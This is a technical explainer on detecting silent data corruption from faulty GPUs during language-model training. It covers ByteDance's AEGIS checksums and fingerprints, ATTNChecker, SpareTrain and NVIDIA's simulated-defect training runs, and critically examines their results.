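AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, works in two stages. A quick check runs immediately after a computation, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the result looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the data needed to confirm the error later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It reports an error only if two runs of the same computation give different bits. Like offline replay, this comparison works only if training is deterministic.

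### Checking a multiplication by adding up rows

AEGIS checks matrix multiplications with a method that Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984, as Khosla notes in *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026). Suppose a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B, and let 1 stand for a column of ones. Multiplying any matrix by this column adds up each of its rows. Because grouping doesn't affect a product of several matrices,

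(AB)1 = A(B1)

The left side multiplies A by B, then adds up each row of the result. The right side adds up each row of B first and multiplies A by the resulting column, which takes far less computation. For example, let the rows of A be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B be (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct product, AB | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| Its row sums, (AB)1 | 41 | 93 |
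| Row sums of B, or B1 | 11 | 15 |
| A(B1) | 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 | 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 |
| Product with one wrong entry | 19, 22 | 43, 58 |
| Its row sums | 41 | 101 |

The wrong entry raises the second row sum to 101, while A(B1) still gives 93, so the second row must contain an error of 8. In the same check on columns, the second column sums to 80 instead of 72. The wrong entry is therefore where that row and column meet, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

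Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the row check takes about 67 million, or 0.05% as many. Moving the extra data adds overhead. The check misses errors that cancel within a row. It also misses errors that were already in A or B, because both sides of the equation use the same wrong input.

### Why rounding hides the error

In practice, the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip because computers round, so the check needs a tolerance. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, and rounding can shift each entry in that range by up to 0.25. In a row of 4,096 such entries, these errors partly cancel but typically still add up to about 9, so an error of 8, as in the example, would look like ordinary rounding.

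Ma and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried the checksum on Amazon's 15 faulty nodes. They took their tolerance from a mathematical limit on rounding error and raised an alarm if

largest difference between the two sides > n × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

Here n is the number of products that add up to one entry, and u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. The double bars stand for the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The limit is valid only if n × u is at most 0.01. For n = 4,096, n × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit numbers, 4 in FP16 and 32 in bfloat16.

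When the researchers ran the check in bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes. (They presumably kept the 32-bit tolerance, because a tolerance of 32 × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖ would be too wide for rounding error to trigger an alarm.) So they trained an eight-layer model in 32-bit numbers. The check raised frequent alarms on Node 14 but few or none on the other 14 nodes.

ByteDance's researchers suggest that the errors were too small for the check to detect, that the extra work left the chips less busy and so caused fewer errors, or that the errors arose outside matrix multiplication. Changing the number format may also have affected the result, since a chip can use different circuits for 32-bit arithmetic.

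The tolerance was very loose. If A and B contain random numbers between −1 and 1, a typical entry of their product is about 21, but the formula gives a tolerance of about 2,000. A single wrong entry would have to be off by about 100 times its normal size to trigger an alarm. The formula allows for the worst case, in which all the rounding errors are in the same direction, which practically never happens.

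Khosla instead measured how far the two sides differ on a healthy GPU, using random matrices of this kind in bfloat16. From about 80 million row differences across 20,000 multiplications, Khosla estimated a tolerance that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. For a typical row, this tolerance is about 13, far tighter than 2,000 even though bfloat16 is the coarser format. Khosla then flipped one bit at a time in the finished matrix products.

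| Flipped bit | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Sign | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

Flipping two or four of the lowest bits at once made no difference. Before collecting any data, Khosla had set a target of detecting 90% of exponent flips, and the check fell short of it. Many of the missed flips probably shrank an entry towards zero, which changes the row sum by no more than the size of the entry.

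Khosla also found that such a check can miss some of the worst errors, those that produce NaN. NaN never counts as greater than a number, so a program that raises an alarm "if the difference exceeds the tolerance" raises none when the difference is NaN. This mistake in the study's own analysis had lowered the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

### Adding up before rounding

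AEGIS avoids most of the rounding problem by adding up each row while the values are still in 32-bit form. A GPU's matrix units multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in 32-bit registers, and round to bfloat16 only when they store the result. This rounding discards 16 mantissa bits. Converting the stored number back to 32 bits only fills the missing places with zeros, as Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi point out in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026).

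Lei and colleagues measured the improvement by injecting errors of different sizes. They expressed each size as a multiple of the median difference seen with 32-bit sums when there was no fault.

| Size of injected error | Detected with 32-bit sums | Detected with bfloat16 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

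By this measure, 32-bit sums are about 10,000 times more sensitive. It is surprising that they detect errors no larger than an ordinary rounding difference, and each trial may have included several injected errors. But experience in production also supports the method. ByteDance confirmed faults only with 32-bit checksums and never located one with bfloat16 sums.

*V-ABFT* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, with a tolerance about 1,000 times tighter before rounding than after. This factor compares the widths of tolerances, while the earlier one compares the sizes of detectable errors, so the two needn't agree.

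Computing sums inside the multiplication requires changing the program that performs it, but many companies use a chip maker's program that they can't modify. Napolean and colleagues have that program output a 32-bit result, which they check and then round. They estimate that the extra data movement makes a multiplication take 11% longer with n = 4,096 and 3% longer with n = 14,336.

They also injected faults into sums that were still in progress. The resulting errors were often only 2 to 9% the size of a typical entry, because a bit that flips early changes a small partial sum and the products added afterwards are correct. Tests that flip bits in finished results, as Khosla's did, may therefore overstate how well a checksum catches real faults.

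### Why the column sums must match in attention

Checking every multiplication inside attention would be expensive, so Lei and colleagues found a single comparison that covers several of them. In attention, the output for each word is a weighted average of vectors that belong to the words in the text. If P contains the weights, with one row per word, and V contains the vectors, the output is O = PV. In the backward pass, the chip receives dO, the gradient for the output, and uses it to compute dV, the gradient for V:

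dV = Pᵀ dO

Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Softmax makes every row of P add up to 1, so every column of Pᵀ also adds up to 1. Multiplying both sides from the left by a row of ones, written 1ᵀ, adds up their columns:

1ᵀ dV = (1ᵀ Pᵀ) dO = 1ᵀ dO

The column sums of dV and dO must therefore match. The calculation divides each row of dO among the rows of dV in shares that add up to 100%, so the total stays the same.

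Suppose there are two words, the rows of P are (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and dO is a single column with the values 2 and 4. The first value of dV is 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3, and the second is 0 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3. The columns of dO and dV both add up to 6. If a fault changes 0.75 to 0.5, the second value of dV becomes 2 and its column adds up to 5.

This comparison also covers earlier steps, because FlashAttention saves memory by not storing P. In the forward pass it stores one number per row, which records the total that softmax divides by, and in the backward pass it recomputes the scores and uses that number to rebuild P. If the chip gets a score wrong in only one of the two passes, that row of the rebuilt P no longer adds up to 1 and the column sums differ.

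The comparison can't detect every error in attention. It misses mistakes in the product PV and in the gradients for the queries and keys. It also misses a mistake in a score if a defect makes the same one both times, because the rebuilt row still adds up to 1.

### Results that training already computes twice

The third check compares the original forward pass with the repeat that some training software runs during the backward pass to save memory, as Adept suggested. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint. The check needs no tolerance because the two fingerprints must match exactly on a healthy chip.

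The fingerprint uses XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. For example, the XOR of 0110 and 0011 is 0101. Over a whole block of numbers, XOR records whether each bit position contains an odd or even number of ones. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out. This could hide some defects, since Alibaba found that flips tend to recur at the same positions. Cancellation is much less likely when errors change many bits irregularly.

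AEGIS fingerprints only the last result in a chain of repeated operations, because an error in an earlier operation normally changes that result too. This keeps the overhead low and also covers operations such as RMS normalization, which the matrix and attention checks don't cover. FlashAttention repeats its score calculations, which allows a similar comparison within a single operation.

### Confirming an error in idle time

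A mismatch between fingerprints proves an error, but a suspicious checksum could come from rounding, so AEGIS repeats part of the computation to find out. GPUs in a pipeline often wait for data from one another, and AEGIS runs these checks during the waits. Any checks left over get a small, fixed amount of time at the end of the training step.

GPU memory is usually almost full, so AEGIS saves as little as possible. For most multiplications, B contains model weights that stay in memory, so AEGIS saves only the row of A with the largest mismatch and the matching row of the result. When the GPU computes gradients for the weights, neither input is guaranteed to stay in memory, so AEGIS saves one row of A, one column of B and the entry of the result computed from them.

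During training, AEGIS raises the tolerance after an alarm, for example by doubling it, and gradually lowers it again after a quiet period. This limits the number of repeats when the values in the model grow, but a large error can briefly make the check less sensitive to smaller ones.

The repeat apparently runs on the same GPU, since Lei and colleagues say AEGIS adds no communication between GPUs. If so, like a replay on the same chips, it would miss a defect that gives exactly the same wrong answer both times. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they observed were irregular, which may be partly because their method can't confirm any other kind.

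With all checks running on up to 1,024 GPUs, AEGIS slowed training by about 1.6% on average when it checked only rows, and by about 2.4% when it also checked columns, as it must for weight gradients. In production jobs on around 10,000 GPUs, ByteDance ran the checksum tests on only a sample of operations, and the slowdown was 0.86%.

### What AEGIS found

Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS detected 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss, so a company that waited for visible failures would have missed the other 15. Those 15 didn't necessarily damage the models, since most of Amazon's faulty nodes produced models of normal quality.

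Comparing repeated results found 12 of the incidents, and the checksums and related warnings found six. ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of operations, so the lower count doesn't show that they are the weaker method. Checksums also work in training runs that repeat little of the forward pass.

Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. That probably helped, but there were only 18 incidents. If the rate had stayed constant and the incidents were independent, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten.

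ByteDance traced one fault to a single part of a chip. When the GPU multiplied certain matrices, wrong values appeared at regular intervals in the result, usually four in a row. All of them came from execution unit 94, one of the small processors on the chip. Its matrix circuits gave wrong answers, while its ordinary arithmetic circuits handled the same inputs correctly. The failing instruction multiplied numbers in the bfloat16 format. The four GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested had made no errors in that format, but ByteDance's fault shows that a company can't assume bfloat16 arithmetic is safe.

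All the incidents came from computation or memory, not from communication between GPUs. Lei and colleagues think this is because network links have several layers of error detection. But Adept once found different weights on a third of its machines, which suggests that data can also be corrupted in transit between machines.

#### Eight machines with known faults

Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines that had already produced silent errors. Three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in FlashAttention, one in RMS normalization and one in memory. They ran a training job ten times on each machine. AEGIS detected all eight machines, though no single check caught them all. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two.

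The diagnostic tests were again at a disadvantage, because ByteDance had already removed GPUs with more obvious defects. The comparison may also favour AEGIS. Ten runs would probably miss a machine like the one where only one in 50 small training jobs went wrong, and the sample can't include machines whose faults nobody has noticed.

#### Missed faults and false alarms

ByteDance periodically replayed training jobs and investigated unexpected crashes and NaNs to look for errors that AEGIS had missed. It found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the main transformer layers, where AEGIS had no checks. AEGIS also doesn't cover some simple operations that treat each number separately. The AdamW update is this kind of operation, so AEGIS may miss errors in it too.

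The number of missed faults could be much higher than one, because a replay exposes a fault only if it recurs.

AEGIS also issues some warnings without repeating a computation to confirm them. It compares the checksum differences of all data-parallel groups and flags a group if its difference is, for example, a million times the 90th percentile. ByteDance received 21 such warnings. Eleven came from GPUs on which engineers could reproduce a fault. Six came from one GPU over a month, but offline tests couldn't reproduce its problem. Three came from different GPUs while a model was warming up, and were probably false alarms. The paper doesn't account for the remaining warning.

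One alarm came from a software bug rather than defective hardware. The training software had read invalid data, which made a program write outside its assigned memory, so a repeated computation gave a different result. AEGIS can't distinguish such a bug from a hardware fault, but the alarm still let the developers know that their run was producing wrong numbers.

### A memory error that ECC missed

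The memory fault was in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where it keeps weights and intermediate results. The GPU stored a 32-bit value during the forward pass, and when it read the value back in the backward pass, one bit had flipped. ECC raised no alarm. AEGIS detected the error because the repeated result no longer matched the original fingerprint. (The paper prints the value with 31 binary digits instead of 32, so it is unclear which bit flipped or how much the value changed.)

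ECC should repair this kind of error, but Lei and colleagues suspect that it failed. The bit may instead have flipped on its way to the memory, before ECC could protect it.

Zheng and colleagues, also from ByteDance, say that ECC protects CPU and GPU memory and that memory was not the source of the silent errors in their cases. However, their ECC error counts can't rule out silent memory errors, because they don't include errors that ECC fails to detect.

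Lei and colleagues also describe a GPU, possibly the same one, in which a diagnostic tool had found a memory fault. After a restart, the GPU passed every offline test, but a month later AEGIS detected silent corruption on it again, and the tool reported the same fault. Memory is therefore probably a rare source of silent errors at ByteDance, but engineers cannot dismiss it.

This fault resembles a bit-flip attack more than any other ByteDance describes, because a single stored bit changed while the arithmetic worked correctly. However, the changed bit was in a temporary value that nobody had chosen. An attacker would more likely change a weight, which would affect every later computation that used it.

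AEGIS would probably miss a weight that changes before a multiplication, because both sides of (AB)1 = A(B1) use the altered weight and still agree. Two runs of the same computation also agree, unless the weight changes between them. Napolean and colleagues exclude corrupted inputs from their method for the same reason. Detecting a changed weight requires comparing the weights with an earlier checksum or another copy.

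### How often silent errors occur

ByteDance counted 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Meta's count for Llama 3 works out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The two companies counted different things, so the rates are not directly comparable, although ByteDance's is almost twice as high.

| Count | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident |
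|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all detected errors | 18 | 1.9 million |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 3 | 12 million |
| Meta, interruptions of Llama 3 training | 6 | 3.5 million |

If we count only errors that interrupted training, as Meta did, ByteDance's rate is less than a third of Meta's. This may be partly because ByteDance's GPUs had passed strict stress tests and ByteDance removed faulty ones as AEGIS found them. Meta's six cases were also suspected rather than confirmed, and ByteDance had only three, so some of the difference could be chance.

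ByteDance's total also depends on how much AEGIS checked, and a higher sampling rate would probably have found more errors. A single GPU that failed several times could also account for several incidents. If Meta had the same ratio of silent to visible errors as ByteDance, it would have had about 30 unnoticed errors in addition to its six interruptions. That estimate is very rough because ByteDance's ratio is based on only three visible failures.

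The number of faulty GPUs may be easier to compare with other companies' figures. If one cluster of 10,000 GPUs had supplied all 35 million GPU-hours, it would have run for about five months, and 13 faulty GPUs would be about one in 770. That rate is close to the usual figure of one in a thousand, even though stress tests had already removed the worst GPUs. If ByteDance spread the work over more GPUs, the rate would be lower.

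### Repairing errors or repeating everything

AEGIS reports an error so that engineers can remove the GPU and go back to a checkpoint. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead repairs wrong values in attention immediately. It uses two checksums for each row or column, a plain sum and a weighted sum that multiplies each value by its position before adding. In the earlier example, the second column should have been 22 and 50, but the chip returned 22 and 58. The plain sum is off by 8 and the weighted sum by 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the second value is wrong, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

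This calculation fails if the wrong value is infinity or NaN, because dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. In these cases, ATTNChecker searches for the bad value directly and reconstructs it from the checksum and the remaining values. It can also repair a whole row or column of errors, but not errors that have spread in both directions. It therefore checks at several points within attention to catch errors before they spread that far.

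Liang and colleagues fine-tuned four small language models on a server with four A100 GPUs and injected infinities, NaNs and extremely large values. ATTNChecker detected and corrected all of them, and slowed training by about 7%. Repairing an error took less than 10% of a training step's time. Reloading a checkpoint and repeating the step took more than 200%, even assuming a checkpoint was saved at every step.

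Those results cover only errors that the researchers injected into attention, mostly of a kind that training software would notice anyway. ATTNChecker also excludes memory errors and assumes one-off faults on healthy hardware, whereas all the faults that AEGIS found recurred on the same GPUs. If a company corrects the numbers but keeps using such a GPU, the GPU can make more errors in computations that ATTNChecker doesn't cover. The repairs would be more useful if the company also treated each one as a warning that the GPU may be faulty.

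*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead runs every operation twice. It reuses forward computations and idle GPU time, so training on up to 32 H200 GPUs was only 3 to 14% slower than without protection. Throughput was 12 to 35% higher than with straightforward duplication.

| System | What it checks | Largest real test | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Lei and colleagues) | Repeated results and a sample of multiplications and attention | Around 10,000 GPUs | 0.86% |
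| ATTNChecker (Liang and colleagues) | Multiplications in attention | 4 GPUs | About 7% |
| SpareTrain (Park and colleagues) | Every operation | 32 GPUs | 3–14% |

On 10,000 GPUs, the 3 to 14% slowdown from full duplication would waste as much computing as 300 to 1,400 GPUs provide, compared with about 86 for AEGIS. Full duplication can catch an error the first time it occurs, as long as the second run doesn't repeat it, while AEGIS may need several errors before one falls within its sample. AEGIS is probably still the better choice for most companies, because ByteDance's defects kept recurring and a sample is likely to catch them eventually. By then, earlier errors may already have changed the weights.

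## NVIDIA's 7,664 training runs with simulated chip defects

The harm a defective GPU does before engineers find it depends partly on how often it makes errors. Tyagi and colleagues, from NVIDIA and two universities, simulated the defects, so they could set this rate. They trained two small language models from scratch 7,664 times in total, each time with one simulated defect, and compared the results with fault-free training.

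### From a stuck circuit to a wrong number

Simulating an entire training run circuit by circuit would take far too long, so the researchers worked in two stages. They first simulated individual parts of a GPU, such as its matrix units, registers and caches, using computations recorded from real training. In each simulation, they fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 and recorded which output values were wrong, which of their bits had changed and how large the errors were. They placed more faults in units that take up more of the chip. This produced over 6,000 error patterns.

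In the second stage, they replayed these patterns during training on 16 H100 GPUs, one of which acted as the faulty chip. They used only patterns from faults that changed the output and that the chip's own checks would miss. Each time the simulated defect occurred, the training software picked a small block of a matrix and altered it according to one of the patterns. Random bit flips would not reproduce some of these patterns well. For example, a stuck output bit in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a very large outlier.

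The models were GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, and GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million. Both learned from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The replayed errors are probably still simpler than real ones. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated stuck circuits in finer detail, using 63 small test programs and over three million hours of simulator time. Among values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit, whereas Tyagi and colleagues' replay was weighted towards single flips. About half of all the wrong values were zeros. That share may be too high for real training, because the test memory initially contained zeros, and a defect that blocked a computation left them there. In a training run, the same defect might leave old numbers instead.

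### How often the defect shows

At each training step, the software randomly decides whether the defect causes a visible error. The fault rate r is the probability that it does. A rate of 1 represents a circuit that fails at every step, while a rate of 0.001 represents an intermittent fault that appears about once in 1,000 steps.

The researchers also chose whether the defect appeared at step 2,571, 5,142 or 7,713. These steps are evenly spaced, so they are probably a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run of about 10,300 steps. If so, a defect that appeared at step 2,571 would disturb about 8 steps at a rate of 0.001, 77 steps at 0.01 and all of the roughly 7,700 remaining steps at a rate of 1.

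Most real defects cause errors much less often than this. Google's median defective accelerator made one error every 1,100 hours, or about one every 660,000 steps if a step takes six seconds. The lowest rate in that example is more than 600 times as high. But some machines are much worse than the median, including an Amazon node whose gradient was wrong at every step.

The coin toss also spreads errors evenly over time, while several of Amazon's nodes produced them in bursts. The replay appears to corrupt only one block of one matrix per faulty step. A stuck circuit could cause errors in every layer that used it, so even a rate of 1 may understate the harm from the worst defects.

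### Four ways a run can go

In FP16, any gradient below about 0.00000006 is too small to represent properly and may become zero. Training software therefore multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient, and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. If a NaN appears, the software skips the weight update and halves the factor.

Tyagi and colleagues sorted the effects of the defects into four types.

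| Outcome | Loss curve | NaNs in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Isolated spikes, then a return to the normal curve | A few |
| Spike and degrade | Frequent spikes, then a steady rise | Many |
| Silent degradation | No spikes, but the loss settles too high | None |
| Gradual drift | Looks the same as a fault-free run | None |

In spike and recover, the software skips the bad update, and the mostly correct updates that follow bring the loss back to normal. Earlier studies typically injected a single error, so they could have seen only this one of the four outcomes. A reader of such a study could easily conclude that training is robust.

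According to the paper, when NaNs come too often, the software skips many updates and halves the factor until the gradients vanish. That explanation makes sense for FP16 but less so for bfloat16, the format used for the paper's example curves. Bfloat16 can represent numbers as small as 10^−38, so a typical gradient would still be nonzero after 50 halvings. Skipped updates probably matter more in bfloat16, but they leave the weights unchanged, so they can't fully explain a loss that keeps rising. In that case, some corrupted updates have probably been applied.

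Silent degradation happens when the errors are large enough to push the weights in the wrong direction but too small to cause a NaN. In gradual drift, the loss looks normal, but the weights move further and further from those of the fault-free run. This drift comes mostly from errors in the backward pass.

The weights also drifted in the other types of run. The distance stayed close to zero at rates up to 0.005 and grew steadily at 0.01 and above. On most of Amazon's faulty nodes, by contrast, the weights drifted at similar speeds however often the nodes made errors. The timing of the simulated defects may explain the difference, since they appeared well after the early steps in which Kwok and colleagues found training most sensitive to tiny changes.

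### How many runs ended normally

The researchers judged each finished model by its perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. The fault-free GPT-2 Small had a perplexity of 28.54, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 28 or 29 equally likely tokens. Repeated fault-free runs differed by up to 1%, so the researchers counted only larger differences as changes.

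Between 57 and 76% of the runs ended within 1% of normal, depending on the model and number format. The results for GPT-2 Small were as follows:

| Format | Within 1% of normal | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

A run counted as crashed if it produced no valid perplexity. These percentages depend on which fault rates the researchers tested, so they aren't the odds that a real training run will survive a defective chip. With more runs at low fault rates, the share of normal results would have been higher.

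Rates from 0.001 to 0.01 had no measurable effect on perplexity in any format, and damage appeared at 0.05 and above. But the weights were already drifting at 0.01, so the unchanged perplexity shows only that the average quality of the predictions stayed the same.

Results varied widely in FP16 runs with an error at every step, the highest rate. The median perplexity was 28.58, almost exactly normal, but the 95th percentile was 192.4, which corresponds to a loss of about 5.26 instead of 3.35. Runs with losses this high finished training but produced bad models. How often a defect causes an error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, as Ma and colleagues also found on real machines.

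Defects that appeared at step 2,571 did more damage than those that appeared later. The researchers' explanation is that a model early in training hasn't yet reached a stable region of the loss surface. They had expected late defects to matter too, because a model near the end of training might be more sensitive to disturbance.

However, a defect that appears early has more time to cause errors. If the runs lasted about 10,300 steps, a defect that started at step 2,571 was active for three times as long as one that started at step 7,713. A fairer test would stop each defect after the same number of errors. In Amazon's follow-up, much of the damage began during warm-up, which gives some independent support for the idea that early training is fragile. NVIDIA's simulated defects may have started too late to affect the most fragile period.

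### Why FP16 degrades and FP8 crashes

FP16 produced the most degraded models, and FP8 had the most crashes. The paper attributes FP16's results to its "wider dynamic range", which it says lets large errors remain finite and damage the model without crashing it, although FP16 has a much narrower range than bfloat16, as the paper's own description of the formats implies. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) gives the limits for both formats. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) gives them for FP8, which has one version for weights and activations (E4M3) and another for gradients (E5M2).

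| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest finite value | Largest factor from one exponent flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | About 65,500 | 65,536 |
| Bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | About 3.4 × 10^38 | About 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 256 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 65,536 |

The paper also wrongly says that bfloat16's eight exponent bits reduce the worst-case effect of a single flip; the table shows that they increase it. Tung and colleagues, who include six of this paper's researchers, correctly write that FP16's smaller exponent makes it less prone than bfloat16 to extreme changes in size.

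FP16's narrow range explains the results better. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768 in FP16 and about 1.7 × 10^38 in bfloat16. When a later step squares these numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the first becomes about a billion, which is wrong but finite. The second overflows to infinity, which can soon lead to a NaN. FP16 therefore leaves more runs alive with large errors in them, while bfloat16 turns more of those errors into crashes. (FP16 also overflows sooner, since anything above about 65,500 becomes infinity, but this seems to have mattered less.)

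FP8 needs a different explanation. The paper suggests that FP8's range is so narrow that a fault either hits the upper limit and does no harm, or causes a NaN. The upper limit does restrict the size of many errors, because software normally scales each block of numbers so that the largest is close to the format's maximum. A corrupted E4M3 value that stays finite therefore can't be much larger than the largest correct one. E4M3 also has no code for infinity, and an infinity converted from a wider format becomes NaN.

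That explains why the surviving FP8 runs were almost normal. The scaling itself may be part of the reason so many others crashed. In FP8 training, matrix multiplications usually produce results in a wider format, which the software then converts to FP8. Suppose the largest correct value in a block is 4, so the software multiplies everything by 112 to reach 448. If a fault raises one value to 4 million before the conversion, and the software adjusts the scale to fit it, the multiplier drops to 0.000112. The correct value of 4 then becomes 0.00045, which E4M3 rounds to zero, and the other correct values in the block also become zero because they are no larger. Whether this happened in these runs depends on how the software set the scale and whether it inserted the errors before the conversion.

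Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by bfloat16 and FP16. They base this on the spread of perplexity, which only finished runs have. A format that crashes on the worst errors will look good because those runs are excluded. If we count every run that crashed or ended with a changed perplexity, the order reverses, with 28% of runs affected for FP16, 33% for bfloat16 and 42% for FP8.

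Which ranking matters depends on the kind of failure a developer most wants to avoid. Developers can easily notice a crash but may not notice a degraded model for weeks. If the main concern is failures that go unnoticed, FP8's are the least dangerous, although they could still be expensive on a large cluster.

### Which errors did the most harm

The researchers injected errors into three kinds of results: the outputs of the forward pass, the gradients that the backward pass sends from layer to layer, and the gradients of the weights. Errors in weight gradients had little effect. At comparable fault rates, errors in either of the other two crashed about 60% of runs.

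The researchers had expected the opposite. They had reasoned that a wrong forward result is used once and discarded, whereas a wrong weight gradient goes directly into the model. They attribute the smaller harm from weight-gradient errors to the optimizer's smoothing and to averaging across GPUs. Averaging across only 16 GPUs shrinks an error by a factor of 16 at most, which does little against an error of 10^30, so the optimizer probably helped more.

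This should not reassure a company much, because the same matrix circuits compute all three kinds of result, so a real defect would sooner or later affect the sensitive computations as well. In describing its method, the paper says that the kind of result affected changed from one error to the next, but it sorts whole runs by kind in its results, so the errors in each run probably affected only one kind.

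The researchers then gave some of the GPT-2 Medium models two language tests. In the Children's Book Test, a model has to fill in a word missing from a story, and in the Winograd Schema Challenge, it has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Models from the spike-and-degrade group did badly on both. Models that had recovered from spikes or drifted gradually had close to normal perplexity, but they also scored lower than the fault-free ones.

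This result is more worrying than Amazon's, where most faulty nodes changed a model's answers without making it clearly worse. Here the scores fell consistently, which suggests real damage, because some should have risen if drift had only produced a different model of equal quality. But the researchers report how much fault-free models differ from one another only for perplexity, not for these tests, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation.

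### What a NaN check can do

The standard safeguard in low-precision training is to check the loss for NaN or infinity and skip the update if either appears. Tyagi and colleagues ran the experiments with and without this check. In FP16 without the check, crashes were the most common bad outcome at rates of 0.05 and above. With the check, spike and recover was the most common. In bfloat16, the check reduced both crashes and severe degradation, while in FP8 it mainly prevented crashes.

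The check didn't catch everything. Some FP16 runs finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal, and some bfloat16 runs finished about 400% above. The check made such cases less common, but extreme ones remained in FP16. Which computation the defect affected predicted the outcome better than whether the check was on.

Xia and colleagues tested a check for infinities and NaNs on two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, both trained from random weights. They injected errors 813 times between steps 1,221 and 2,035, flipping four random bits in each affected number.

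| Numbers corrupted each time | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Final loss 0.017 to 0.023 too high | The same |
| 100,000 | Training diverged | Final loss 0.118 to 0.127 too high |

The check did not help against the small errors. It kept training going despite the large ones, but the extra loss corresponds to a perplexity about 13% higher. The check takes almost no time, so there is little reason to leave it out, but a run that it keeps going may still produce a poor model.

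One reason is that defects seldom produce a NaN directly. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, only about 1% of wrong values were NaN or infinity. A check on the loss can catch more than that, because a huge finite number can turn into a NaN several operations later, but it will miss wrong values that never lead to a NaN.

Another reason is that skipping a step doesn't undo earlier damage. In Amazon's follow-up study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), skipping didn't save the widest model because its gradients had started to grow before the first NaN.

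A NaN may be more useful as a warning. In the simulated FP16 runs on GPT-2 Small, 14.6% had a NaN or infinity in the loss at some point, and roughly 60% of those finished with a higher perplexity. That is about 9% of all runs, compared with 11.0% that finished with a changed perplexity. About four out of five degraded models had therefore given a visible sign of trouble, and an engineer who investigated it could have found the defect. (The same figures imply that at most 6% of runs crashed after a NaN in the loss, although 16.7% crashed. Either most crashes had another cause, or the paper counted the two differently.)

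NVIDIA's training software, Megatron, can start such an investigation automatically. According to *core.rerun_state_machine*, a page of NVIDIA's technical documentation, Megatron can repeat a step when the loss is NaN or unusually large. It first repeats the step on the same GPU. If the result is different, it reports a "transient" error, a label that would also cover many intermittent faults in the sense used here. If the result is the same, it tries another GPU. A different result there suggests a persistent fault, and the same result means the original was correct. Megatron repeats only the current step, so it can't find an error from an earlier step that caused the loss to jump later.

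### Small models and one defect at a time

Tyagi and colleagues chose small models so that they could complete thousands of runs, and that number is the study's main strength. The results may not apply to models a thousand times larger. In FP16, 13.8% of GPT-2 Medium runs were degraded, compared with 11.0% of GPT-2 Small runs. The researchers suggest that larger models offer more opportunities for silent damage, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Using a single dataset made the runs easier to compare, but different text could produce different gradients and so a different sensitivity to errors.

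The simulated runs were also short. Llama 3's 54 days of training contained nearly 800,000 steps of six seconds each. A defect with a rate of 0.01 would disturb almost 8,000 of them, about 100 times as many as in the simulated runs. Training may tolerate these just as well, since 99% of steps would still be correct, but no run in the study was long enough to test this.

A larger cluster could make errors less or more harmful. Averaging over 1,000 data-parallel groups would dilute finite errors far more than averaging over 16 GPUs, but it wouldn't stop a NaN. Other ways of dividing a model among GPUs could also change how far an error spreads.

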